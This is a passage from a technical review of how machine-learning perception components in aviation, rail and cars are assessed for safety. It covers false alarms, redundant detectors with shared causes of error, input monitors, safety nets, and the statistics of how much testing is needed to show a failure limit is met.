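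The second network removed five-sixths of the false positives and lowered recall by only 1.4 percentage points. This is a better trade-off than raising a single threshold usually gives, because the second network adds information. AirTrack finds 96% of encounters despite a recall of only 46%, because most of the aircraft it misses are distant. Its recall stays above 95% out to 700 metres.

These results do not show that AirTrack would have met the challenge's hourly limit. Its 65 false positives per hour would amount to 0.5 alarms only if the average false track lasted 130 images, or 13 seconds. The 96% figure is also not directly comparable with the baseline's 66.9%, because the same kind of baseline model reached 93.8% in AirTrack's tests, with ten times as many false positives per image as the challenge's single-image ranking allowed. A detection rate is of little use for judging progress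 without a false-alarm rate measured on the same data.

In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) put AirTrack into a complete avoidance system for drones. They simulated 12,000 encounters in which the aircraft would always have come too close without avoidance. With the system, the aircraft still came too close in 10% of encounters when the other aircraft was above the horizon and in 91% when it was below. In comparable flight tests, the aircraft came too close in none of six encounters above the horizon and four of six below. A small aircraft is much harder to pick out against trees and buildings than against open sky.

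Kapoor and colleagues report that false positives often disrupt the avoidance controller, so they added filters to remove most of them. Their main metrics are all based on the distance and closing speed between aircraft, and every test scenario included another aircraft. The results therefore show how well the system avoids traffic, but not how often it would maneuver when no other aircraft is nearby.

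Poor images reduce performance further. In *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception*, Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) compared detectors by average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all decision thresholds. YOLOX scored highest on clean images, at 69.3, but fell to 43.8 on images with simulated bad weather, blur and sensor faults. YOLOv5 fell only from 64.6 to 53.5, so a developer who compared the two on clean images alone would choose the one that performs worse on poor images.

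Loukovitis and colleagues also developed a filter that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. They trained the detector on aeroplanes and helicopters and treated drones as unknown. Their best version gave a known aircraft a higher confidence than an unknown object in about 98% of comparisons. Such a filter could remove many false alarms, but it could also improve a false-alarm measure by suppressing warnings about drones, which aircraft also need to avoid.

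Systems without a learned detector also have trouble. In 2025 flight tests for the FAA, the aircraft automation company Reliable Robotics combined ground radar and transponder signals with a version of ACAS X. The system gave appropriate guidance in only 67.7% of the encounters considered. Radar tracks sometimes disappeared for no clear reason, and the company suspects that poor transponder tracks caused some of the bad guidance.

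### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Recall and false-alarm rates count all errors of one kind equally, but a missed aircraft matters more when there is just enough time to avoid it. ACAS X assigns each outcome a penalty, which is very large for a collision and smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. An optimisation works backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the expected penalty of every available action in every situation, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, the best choice can be to wait until it is clear whether that aircraft will pass above or below.

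The system must still meet both budgets, whatever costs developers choose. If the cost assigned to alerts is high enough, the policy with the lowest total cost may lead to more collisions than the budget allows. Developers therefore have to calculate both rates for the finished system and adjust the costs if either rate is too high. For ACAS X, this cycle of testing and adjustment took 15 months.

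Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, apply similar reasoning to the training of a detector. They start with a fixed avoidance controller and a rough model of how often the detector misses an aircraft in each situation. From these they calculate the risk of a miss, based on how little vertical separation would remain when the aircraft meet. The importance of detecting an aircraft in a given situation is

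weight = risk if the detector misses it − risk if the detector finds it.

The weight is low when the aircraft is far away, because the detector will have more chances to respond. It is also low when a collision has become unavoidable. It is highest when the aircraft can still escape if the detector responds now.

The researchers used these risks to generate more training images of situations with high weights. They also added the risk to the training loss, so that the network became more confident where a detection mattered most. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated images and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision without avoidance. The extra training images reduced near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. The modified loss alone helped only slightly, and combining the two reduced near collisions by 37%.

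Average recall barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.39, as did precision, from 0.78 to 0.79, so checking recall against a target would not have identified the safer networks. In terms of the per-encounter limit, the method moves misses from images where they are dangerous to images where they are harmless. The simulated aircraft flew straight, nearly head-on paths, and Corso and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee safety. Their risk calculation also assumes that an error depends only on the current situation, not on earlier images, so it does not directly suit a component with a tracker.

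The method leaves out false alarms. Corso and colleagues argue that false positives make the system less efficient but do not affect the risk of collision. This holds in their simulation, where another aircraft is always present and the airspace is otherwise empty, but it would not hold if a false alarm made the aircraft dive towards the ground or into other traffic. The reported precision doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur in empty sky, because every test image contained an aircraft. On those images, a recall of 0.38 and a precision of 0.78 imply about one false positive for every nine images. To include false alarms, developers could add empty scenes to the training and penalise needless manoeuvres, more heavily near the ground.

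## Redundant sensors, monitors and shared causes of error

AirTrack missed nearly 4% of encounters in its tests. The hypothetical aircraft in the earlier example could miss at most 0.1% with a pilot aboard and 0.001% without one. Engineers who cannot improve a detector that much can add a second channel, so that the aircraft misses an object only if both channels miss it. In the fault tree this is an AND gate, like the one that allowed each coolant pump to fail 2,500 times as often as the pipe.

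### What a second detector is worth

Suppose that two detectors each miss 1% of encounters, and that the component reports an aircraft if either detector finds it. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

of encounters. Now suppose that 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the other. The beta-factor model, which engineers use for hardware such as the coolant pumps, separates these misses from the rest:

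P(both miss) = β × m + ((1 − β) × m)².

Here m is each detector's miss probability per encounter and β is the fraction of its misses with a shared cause. The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers coincidences between unrelated misses. With m = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is

0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³.

This is eleven times the figure for independent detectors and just over the limit that applies with a pilot aboard. The table shows other values of β. In the last column, a shared cause makes all three detectors fail.

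| Misses with a shared cause (β) | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻³ |

Adding more detectors can't reduce the miss probability below β × m. With β at 10%, redundancy can reduce it by a factor of ten at most. For three such detectors to meet the autonomous aircraft's limit of 10⁻⁵, β would have to be slightly below 0.1%.

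A shared cause does not have to be a shared defect. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in haze, where each detector misses 15%, and that each misses about 0.26% of the others. The average is still 1%. Suppose also that within haze, and within clear air, the two detectors miss independently. They then both miss

0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

of encounters, the same as with a β of 10%. The detectors could have different designers, code and training data and still produce this result, because they find the same encounters hard.

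An AND gate is therefore valid for learned channels if engineers apply it separately within each condition and then add the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. They need both channels' miss rates in every condition that makes the task harder for both, including conditions nobody has thought of. Alternatively, they can run both channels on the same encounters and count the joint misses. Without either kind of evidence, engineers following the FAA's circular would treat the pair as a single failure.

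### Candidates for the second channel

The first channel in this comparison is a camera with a neural network.

| Second channel | Causes of misses it still shares with the first |
|---|---|
| Same design and training images, different starting weights | Gaps and labelling mistakes in the training data, camera faults, hard scenes |
| Different design and training images, same camera | Dirt on the lens, glare, haze, distant objects, conditions missing from both training sets |
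| Second camera with the same network | Glare, haze, confusing backgrounds, every weakness of the network |
| Radar | Small objects, objects close to the ground, faults in the software that combines the channels |
| The pilot's eyes | Glare, haze, confusing backgrounds, distant objects |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested how much the first two options help on small image-classification tasks, including handwritten characters. They trained pairs of networks with increasingly different training data, architectures and starting weights, and compared which images each network got wrong. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. If two traffic detectors that each miss 1% of encounters had this correlation, they would both miss the same encounter about 0.6% of the time, so the second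 detector would catch only about four in ten of the first one's misses.

The researchers also retrained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different "sensors", which were up to five flat views of a three-dimensional digit, reduced the correlation more than separate training did, but not enough to match independent channels. Gottschalk and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. The tasks are far simpler than finding an aircraft, so 0.60 is not a value to use in a real fault tree. A developer who wants to use a correlation of zero still needs evidence for it.

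Multiplying error probabilities is easier to justify when the sensors work on different physical principles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. It treats dangerous misses separately from "ghosts", which are dangers that do not exist, and says that errors of each type are likely to be approximately independent between sensors. Separating them makes sense because a false radar echo does not make the camera more likely to miss an aircraft.

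Radar sends out its own signal, so darkness and a low sun don't affect it and haze hardly does. But a small drone returns a weak radar echo and also covers few pixels in a camera image. An aircraft just above the ground can disappear among radar echoes from the terrain, and the ViSafe flight tests showed that cameras also struggle there. Camera and radar errors could therefore be nearly independent for airliners at altitude but strongly dependent for drones over a forest.

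Most conditions that impair the camera also impair the pilot's vision. In the earlier example with haze, pilots overlooked 15% of all aircraft but 50% of those the detector had missed. The landing study by Balduzzi and colleagues also relies on the pilot. Its hazard table classes the loss of guidance as minor because the crew can land visually, and it assumes daylight and good visibility, which the camera also needs. The pilot is also the safeguard against unannounced wrong guidance, which the table classes as major. In an illustrative table for autonomous landing, the same failure is catastrophic, and the researchers require an independent function to cross-check the guidance.

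### Four networks with the same training

The landing system estimates the runway's geometry with an ensemble, a group of four networks that all do the same task. They have the same architecture and similar training, and differ only in their random starting weights. The system averages their estimates and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This only works if the networks fail on different images, since four networks that make the same mistake will agree.

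Balduzzi and colleagues support this assumption with a 2017 paper, which found that networks with different starting weights fail differently. They did not measure how often their own four networks failed together, and they say a complete assessment should study and justify the differences.

Their results give some support to each side. The four networks disagreed more than the researchers expected of such similar models, which they suspect may be a sign of instability. On runways absent from the training data, however, the errors had a consistent bias. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, so a bias that remains is probably common to the networks, as one would expect when their training images all have the same gap. An ensemble may well correct isolated errors on single images, but it offers little protection where the training data are sparse.

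Developers could settle the question for a particular ensemble by testing its members on the same images and comparing their failures. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for the reliability of object detectors working together, meant to guide the choice of design.

### Two different networks that must agree

Dmitriev and colleagues separated their channels much more thoroughly in the 2023 version of the runway sign classifier. One network is a YOLOv2 model written in MATLAB, with a 19-layer core. The other is a Faster R-CNN model written in Python. It has a 50-layer core and proposes regions before classifying them. Different people developed the two networks and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

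The two networks still share some causes of error. Both depend on the same forward-facing camera, and the same data requirements, which specify only three American airports, apply to both training sets. If those requirements omit a condition, both networks may perform poorly in it.

The researchers argue that with this architecture, each network needs only development assurance level D for the system to meet level C. EASA does not yet accept this reduction.

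A safety monitor passes on a result only if both networks give the same type of sign and their boxes overlap sufficiently. A wrong report therefore requires matching mistakes from both networks, which a fault tree represents with an AND gate. The second network does not reduce missed signs, because a miss by either network is enough for the monitor to block a correct report, so misses go under an OR gate.

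Suppose each network has a recall of 0.9 and misses signs independently of the other. Both then find the sign in only 81% of images. With Pai's 6-of-12 confirmation rule, the component would overlook 2.9 × 10⁻³ of signs, 14 times the limit, whereas one network alone would overlook 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. If the networks always missed the same images, the second would cause no extra misses, so correlated misses are helpful when both channels must agree, although they are harmful when either channel can raise a report.

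With two channels, engineers have to choose between reducing misses and reducing false alarms, but three channels with a two-out-of-three vote can reduce both. If each channel independently misses 1% of encounters, the vote misses about 0.03%. It reduces independent false alarms in the same way.

Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks miss the same sign. Their evidence that the networks are dissimilar is the distribution of overlaps between the two networks' boxes, with a reported mean of 0.66 and standard deviation of 0.54. The standard deviation must be an error, because values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47. Even a correct distribution would be weak evidence, because two networks can draw slightly different boxes around easy signs and still miss all the same hard ones.

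### Six channels on a freight train

The clearest attempt to reach a small hazard rate by multiplying the probabilities of perception errors comes from the railways. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) considers driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

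The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, although the researchers would also accept two differently trained networks. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it runs into an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

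The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day:

- One module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles.
- At two events in 24 hours, this gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, over a thousand times the limit. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs.)
- Three modules give (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times better than the limit.

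The last step assumes that the modules are independent because they have different training and different image-recognition software. If 10% of each channel's misses had a cause common to all six, the train would miss at least 0.4% of obstacles. The hazard rate would then be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 3,300 times the limit and higher than the calculated rate for one module. To meet the limit, no more than about one miss in 33,000 could have a common cause.

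Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence for the two channels within a module. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-square test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This is a questionable substitute for comparing the channels' misses. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so they could fail the test. Even if the channels rely on different pixels, both could still miss a grey obstacle at dusk.

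The analysis treats weather as a common cause. It assumes that at least one channel will detect fog, snow or a sandstorm, because the images lose all distinct shapes or turn into noise, and that the train will then stop. Light haze is harder to handle because it can hide a distant obstacle while the rails and nearby trees remain clear.

Stopping is also a much better response for a freight train than for an aircraft. A false report from any one of the six channels stops the train. An aircraft on final approach can't wait in place while someone checks, and a go-around for every disagreement would add its own risks.

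The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy of this kind only as protection against random hardware faults. The researchers therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include errors left over from imperfect machine learning. The same issue arises in aviation, where Pai departs from SAE's convention on basic events.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

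A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, often called an out-of-distribution detector, estimates whether an image resembles the training data, without looking for the object itself. If it flags an image, the system can warn the crew, ignore the network's output or take a cautious action.

A flag can change the severity of a failure even though the object remains undetected. In the assessment by Cima and colleagues, for example, losing traffic detection while a threat is present is less severe if the system announces the loss. The strictest budget then applies only to misses that the monitor fails to announce. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in unfamiliar conditions, that the detector misses half of these, and that the monitor fails to flag 10% of the ones the detector misses. The unannounced misses come to

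0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

of encounters, half the limit with a pilot aboard. Misses in familiar conditions have to fit into the other half.

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, put a monitor into a fault tree for a car. The car brakes if the detector finds an obstacle or if the monitor flags the image. Both programs share one small processor, and either can run out of time. This leads to two top events:

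- **The car fails to brake for an obstacle** if the detector misses it or runs out of time, AND the monitor does not flag the image or runs out of time.
- **The car brakes without an obstacle** if the detector reports one by mistake, OR the monitor flags an image of a clear road.

The monitor offers no protection when the detector misses an obstacle in a familiar image, because a monitor that works correctly flags only unfamiliar images. It can also cause needless braking when it correctly flags an unfamiliar image, since the road may well be empty.

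The researchers calculate the probabilities by assuming that the monitor's result is independent of the detector's unless one of them runs out of time. This is an odd assumption, because a monitor is meant to raise more flags when the detector is likely to be wrong. If the monitor flags 20% of all images and is independent, it also flags 20% of the images in which the detector misses an obstacle, which is no better than braking at random on one image in five. A good monitor flags a larger share of the misses than that, but a poor one could flag a smaller share, for instance if the detector tends to miss grey cars on grey roads and the monitor rates such images as especially ordinary. Developers therefore have to measure how often the monitor flags the detector's actual misses.

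The researchers tested the design on simulated street scenes with added rain. Their risk score counts a failure to brake three times as heavily as needless braking. At four images per second, adding a monitor lowered the score from 0.634 to 0.210. The paper reports this as a 42.3% reduction, but that is the absolute difference between the scores, and the relative reduction is 67%. The best design reduces the width of the detector's images from 192 to 160 pixels, which leaves processing time for the monitor. At five images per second, no design met the processing limit.

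Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which implies that this would happen in more than one image in ten. Yuhas and Easwaran also acknowledge that their calculation treats successive images as independent, although rain rarely changes from one image to the next.

The landing system has a monitor based on the uncertainty of its four networks. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on runway images and on images that the system had mistaken for runways in flight. At the chosen threshold, they report a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. The way these figures change with the threshold shows that the monitor accepts 96.4% of valid runway images and that 98.6% of the images it accepts are valid. The fault tree needs the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts, which precision does not provide because precision changes with the mix of images in the test.

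The test also doesn't show how often the monitor would reject a real runway on which the network is badly wrong, which is the most worrying case. Its invalid images contained no runway, whereas the network's large errors occurred on real runways that were missing from its training data.

A monitor that rejects valid images also lowers recall. If the sign detector had a recall of 0.9 and a monitor discarded 3.6% of sign images, the effective recall would be 86.8%. Even if errors were independent, the component would then miss 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, one and a half times the limit. The valid images that the landing system's monitor rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close, so such rejections would probably occur in consecutive images.

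In the illustrative table for autonomous landing, losing the monitoring function is itself catastrophic, and the function needs development assurance level A. A second neural network would be a difficult choice for the monitor, which is one reason to prefer conventional software.

### Safety nets

A safety net is a conventional component that replaces a network's output wherever the network is known to be wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built two safety nets for simplified versions of ACAS X in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The full ACAS X table of advisories is too large for current aircraft computers, but neural networks can compress it.

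The researchers ran the networks on every situation in the original table and recorded each wrong answer in a smaller lookup table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses a network only if the situation is not listed there. The combined system therefore matches the original table's advisory in every situation that table lists.

| System | Situations in the table | Correct without the lookup table | Combined size |
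|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 36 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

A full table for ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB. The guarantee doesn't depend on independence or on any error probability. A worse network only makes the lookup table larger.

The guarantee depends on having a finite list of inputs and a correct answer for each. Real distances and speeds fall between the listed values, so the software rounds them to the nearest listed situation. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the values in between to future work. No such list is possible for camera images, because the number of different 128 × 128 pixel colour images has more than 118,000 digits and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

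A safety net could still protect the step after detection, in which the system chooses a manoeuvre. The advisory would then be correct for any aircraft that the detector reports, but there would be no advisory for an aircraft that it misses. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that all aircraft broadcast their positions.

Conventional software can check some detections against other information. The landing system uses satellite navigation and a runway database to work out whether a runway could be in view. A similar check with an airport map could reveal that the camera missed a No Entry sign, although a newly installed sign might be missing from both the map and the training images. No map is available for checking whether the camera missed an aircraft that does not broadcast its position.

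## How much testing could show that the limit is met

Under the derived targets, the braking system's component may miss at most one No Entry sign in 5,000, and its network should find the sign in about 90% of images. Engineers have to test the finished component to find out whether it meets these targets, and the smaller the permitted failure rate, the longer the testing takes.

### The zero-failure rule

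Suppose a component misses a fraction p of encounters and testers present it with n independent ones. The probability that it misses none is (1 − p)^n. The testers want a component that only just breaks the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To show that the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign is met, a test must cover 15,000 signs without a miss. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, it must cover 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

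The 95% confidence describes how often the test catches a bad component, but a good component can also fail. A component that misses one sign in 20,000 has a quarter of the allowed miss rate, yet more than half the time it would miss at least one of 15,000 signs and fail the test. Testers can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows a few misses. Each row of the table gives the same 95% confidence.

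| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Chance that a component four times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they add more signs after every miss until the results fit a row, a bad component has more than a 5% chance of passing.

Counting encounters instead of hours greatly shortens testing for a component that the aircraft seldom needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected test time before the first failure of a program whose allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. If testing one input takes 0.1 seconds, the expected time is 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs per second in service, about 32 years for one that receives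 an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month.

A sign detector is a slow system in this sense. Its 12 images of a sign span 1.2 seconds. A computer could therefore replay 15,000 encounters in five hours, but collecting that many different encounters is harder.

### What 26,393 images would show

Pai calculates a test size for the network in images. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from the true average. The required number of images is

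η ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a larger difference. Pai takes half the gap between the two per-image limits, 0.124 and 0.1, so ε = 0.012. With δ = 10⁻³, the result is 26,393 independent images.

If the network misses at most 10% of these images, the developers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%, within the 12.4% limit. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. With the usual normal approximation, only about 6,800 images would be needed.

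Pai chooses δ to match the order of magnitude of the failure budget, but the two are unrelated. The budget limits how often the alert fails in service, while δ is the chance that one test campaign misleads the developers.

The test also provides little evidence that the component meets the limit per sign, because a few hard scenes can use up the failure budget while the average recall stays high. At 12 images per sign, 26,393 images cover only about 2,200 signs. Even if the component confirmed every sign, the zero-failure rule would support a limit of only about one miss in 730 signs.

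Applying Hoeffding's inequality to whole signs would not help either. Measuring the encounter miss probability to within 10⁻⁴ at 99.9% confidence would take 380 million signs, because the inequality does not account for how rare misses are. The zero-failure rule needs about 35,000 signs to show at the same confidence that the component meets its limit.

### Counting scenes instead of images

Both formulas assume independent results. Survey statisticians correct for grouped data with the design effect, which converts a sample into the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

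effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the total number of images, k is the number from each scene, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same scene. A scene can be a sign, an airport or a flight, depending on what the images have in common.

Suppose the developers collect 26,400 images at 100 airports, 264 at each, and the correlation within an airport is 0.05. The effective sample size is

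26,400 ÷ (1 + 263 × 0.05) ≈ 1,870.

Collecting ten times as many images at the same airports raises the equivalent number of independent images only to about 1,990. This number can never exceed the number of airports divided by ρ, which is 2,000. At 12 images per airport, matching Pai's 26,393 independent images would take about 41,000 images from 3,400 airports.

Testers should therefore sample the largest unit whose members are likely to fail together. For the braking system, they could randomly pick airports from the operational design domain and taxi operations from a whole year, then record every sign on each route. For a runway detector, they need a random sample of runways that are not in the training data. For a traffic detector, the unit may be a flight, because the same haze can affect every encounter in it.

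The zero-failure rule then applies to these larger units. If the component works at 50 randomly chosen airports, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails systematically at no more than about 6% of airports. This is far above the one encounter in 5,000 that very hard scenes may make up. No sample of airports is likely to close that gap, but a manufacturer can avoid the problem by approving the component only for tested airports. The airports are then no longer a sample, and only the light, weather and camera condition still vary.

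### Biased samples

A large test can also mislead because the wrong images got into it. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that developers will never have enough images to test a vision system for a safety-critical task. For a measured accuracy, they use a formula from sampling theory:

average squared error = E[r²] × ((N − 1) ÷ n) × (1 − n ÷ N) × σ².

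N is the number of images that could occur, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the results. The important term is r, the correlation between whether an image gets into the test and whether the network handles it correctly. In a random sample, r² averages 1 ÷ (N − 1), so N almost disappears from the formula and the error shrinks as n grows. In a biased sample, N stays in the formula, and it is huge. With r = 0.1, testing half of all possible images is no more accurate than testing a random sample of 100.

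Goldman and Tsotsos conclude from this example that developers would need to test half of all possible images to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy. That goes too far, because the largest possible value of r shrinks as the sample becomes a smaller fraction of the population, so r cannot stay at 0.1 when that fraction is tiny. But their more general point still holds. If 1% of signs in service are covered in snow and nobody photographed one, testing the network on a million more photographs of clean signs will not reveal that it misses the snow-covered ones.

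Whether "never" is right depends on how the images were collected. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. An airline that records every taxi operation of its fleet on camera could likewise use the images as a random sample of its own future operations, though not of another airline's.

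Research on camera-based landing is still some way from this. *LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that such studies typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail the operational design domain behind their images. A case study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) assumes clear daylight, no fog and a fully visible runway, so a test under those assumptions provides no evidence about a hazy approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) says that test results alone cannot easily distinguish a network that has learned a general rule from one that relies on a coincidence in its data, and proposes examining the network's internal workings as well.

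### The 1993 arguments about ordinary software

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the low failure rates required in aviation. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

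They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to find and fix errors, then extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to one program's failure probability, which fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers found six errors. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 errors were corrected, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is redundancy. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, two will fail together at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of noticing the difference. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence for unreliable programs but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a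 program on a million inputs and found many more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an observer's prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no useful beliefs and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the program a probability of

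t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore even. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer has to have seen a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini object to claims that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement when nobody has evidence that it does. They point out that a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and neither paper concludes that the requirement is absurd.

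Both papers are about ordinary software, but their statistics apply equally to a neural network because they treat the program as a black box. The braking alert's limit of one miss in 5,000 is well within what testing can demonstrate, provided that the test encounters are representative.

### Using prior evidence

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of encounters needed. Conservative Bayesian inference asks an assessor for a limited statement of belief, considers every prior distribution that fits it, and reports the lowest resulting confidence. In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. With independent tests, the least favourable prior puts the other 25% right at the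 limit. After n tests without a failure, the confidence is

0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n ÷ (0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)^n).

It reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, about a third fewer than the 30,000 needed under the zero-failure rule. This reduction is valid only if the assessor can justify the 75%.

A good track record justifies only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful products in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the standard "uninformative" priors can also be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare, because they add unjustified assumptions.

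Salako and Zhao then let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. The assessor's confidence rises at first but starts to fall after enough tests without a failure. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail several times in a million demands. If it never does, the assessor should suspect that the tests are all easy in the same way, or that the checking procedure misses failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the tests can reveal failures. Each failure still greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more.

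Confidence levels off instead of declining if the system might contain no faults at all, as with a very simple reactor protection system. The developers of a neural network can't use this exception, because they expect the network to make mistakes.

### Simulation and formal proof

A simulator can produce rare scenes on demand. With importance sampling, testers simulate hard scenes far more often than they occur in service, then weight each miss by its real frequency. Suppose a low sun stands behind one sign in 1,000, and the component misses 10% of those signs and no others. It then misses 10⁻⁴ of all signs. In 15,000 ordinary encounters, testers would see about 15 such scenes and one or two misses. If they simulate 1,000 of them, they will see about 100 misses, and

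0.001 × (100 ÷ 1,000) = 10⁻⁴,

with a statistical error of only about 10%.

The saving holds only if the figure of one in 1,000 comes from real operations and simulated glare affects the network as real glare does. The estimate leaves out any condition that nobody thought to simulate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging results correct then limit confidence. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator hides a serious weakness, a billion more runs will not reduce that chance.

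A formal proof guarantees a property for every input in a defined set, without sampling. *LARD 2.0* describes work that uses such proofs to show that networks for locating points on a runway give robust output. Goldman and Tsotsos object that these proofs generally cover only small changes to given images. A proof for all images would need a mathematical description of every image that could occur, and nobody can write one that covers, for example, a No Entry sign in the rain. Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the network, such as the confirmation rule, because engineers can completely specify how that software should behave.

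### Service experience and looser budgets

An aircraft in service meets real signs in the right proportions. If 100 aircraft each make three flights a day and pass two signs per flight, they pass 15,000 signs in 25 days. The component could run during this time with its alerts recorded but not shown to the crew. However, 25 days in July would include no snow, so a full year would provide much better evidence.

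Somebody also has to find the misses, which is difficult because a missed sign leaves no alert in the log. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out how to turn the logs of a self-driving car's safety monitor into counted errors:

1. Record every decision with its inputs, the software version and the driving conditions.
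2. Decide what the right answer was by a rule fixed in advance that does not use the monitor's own score.
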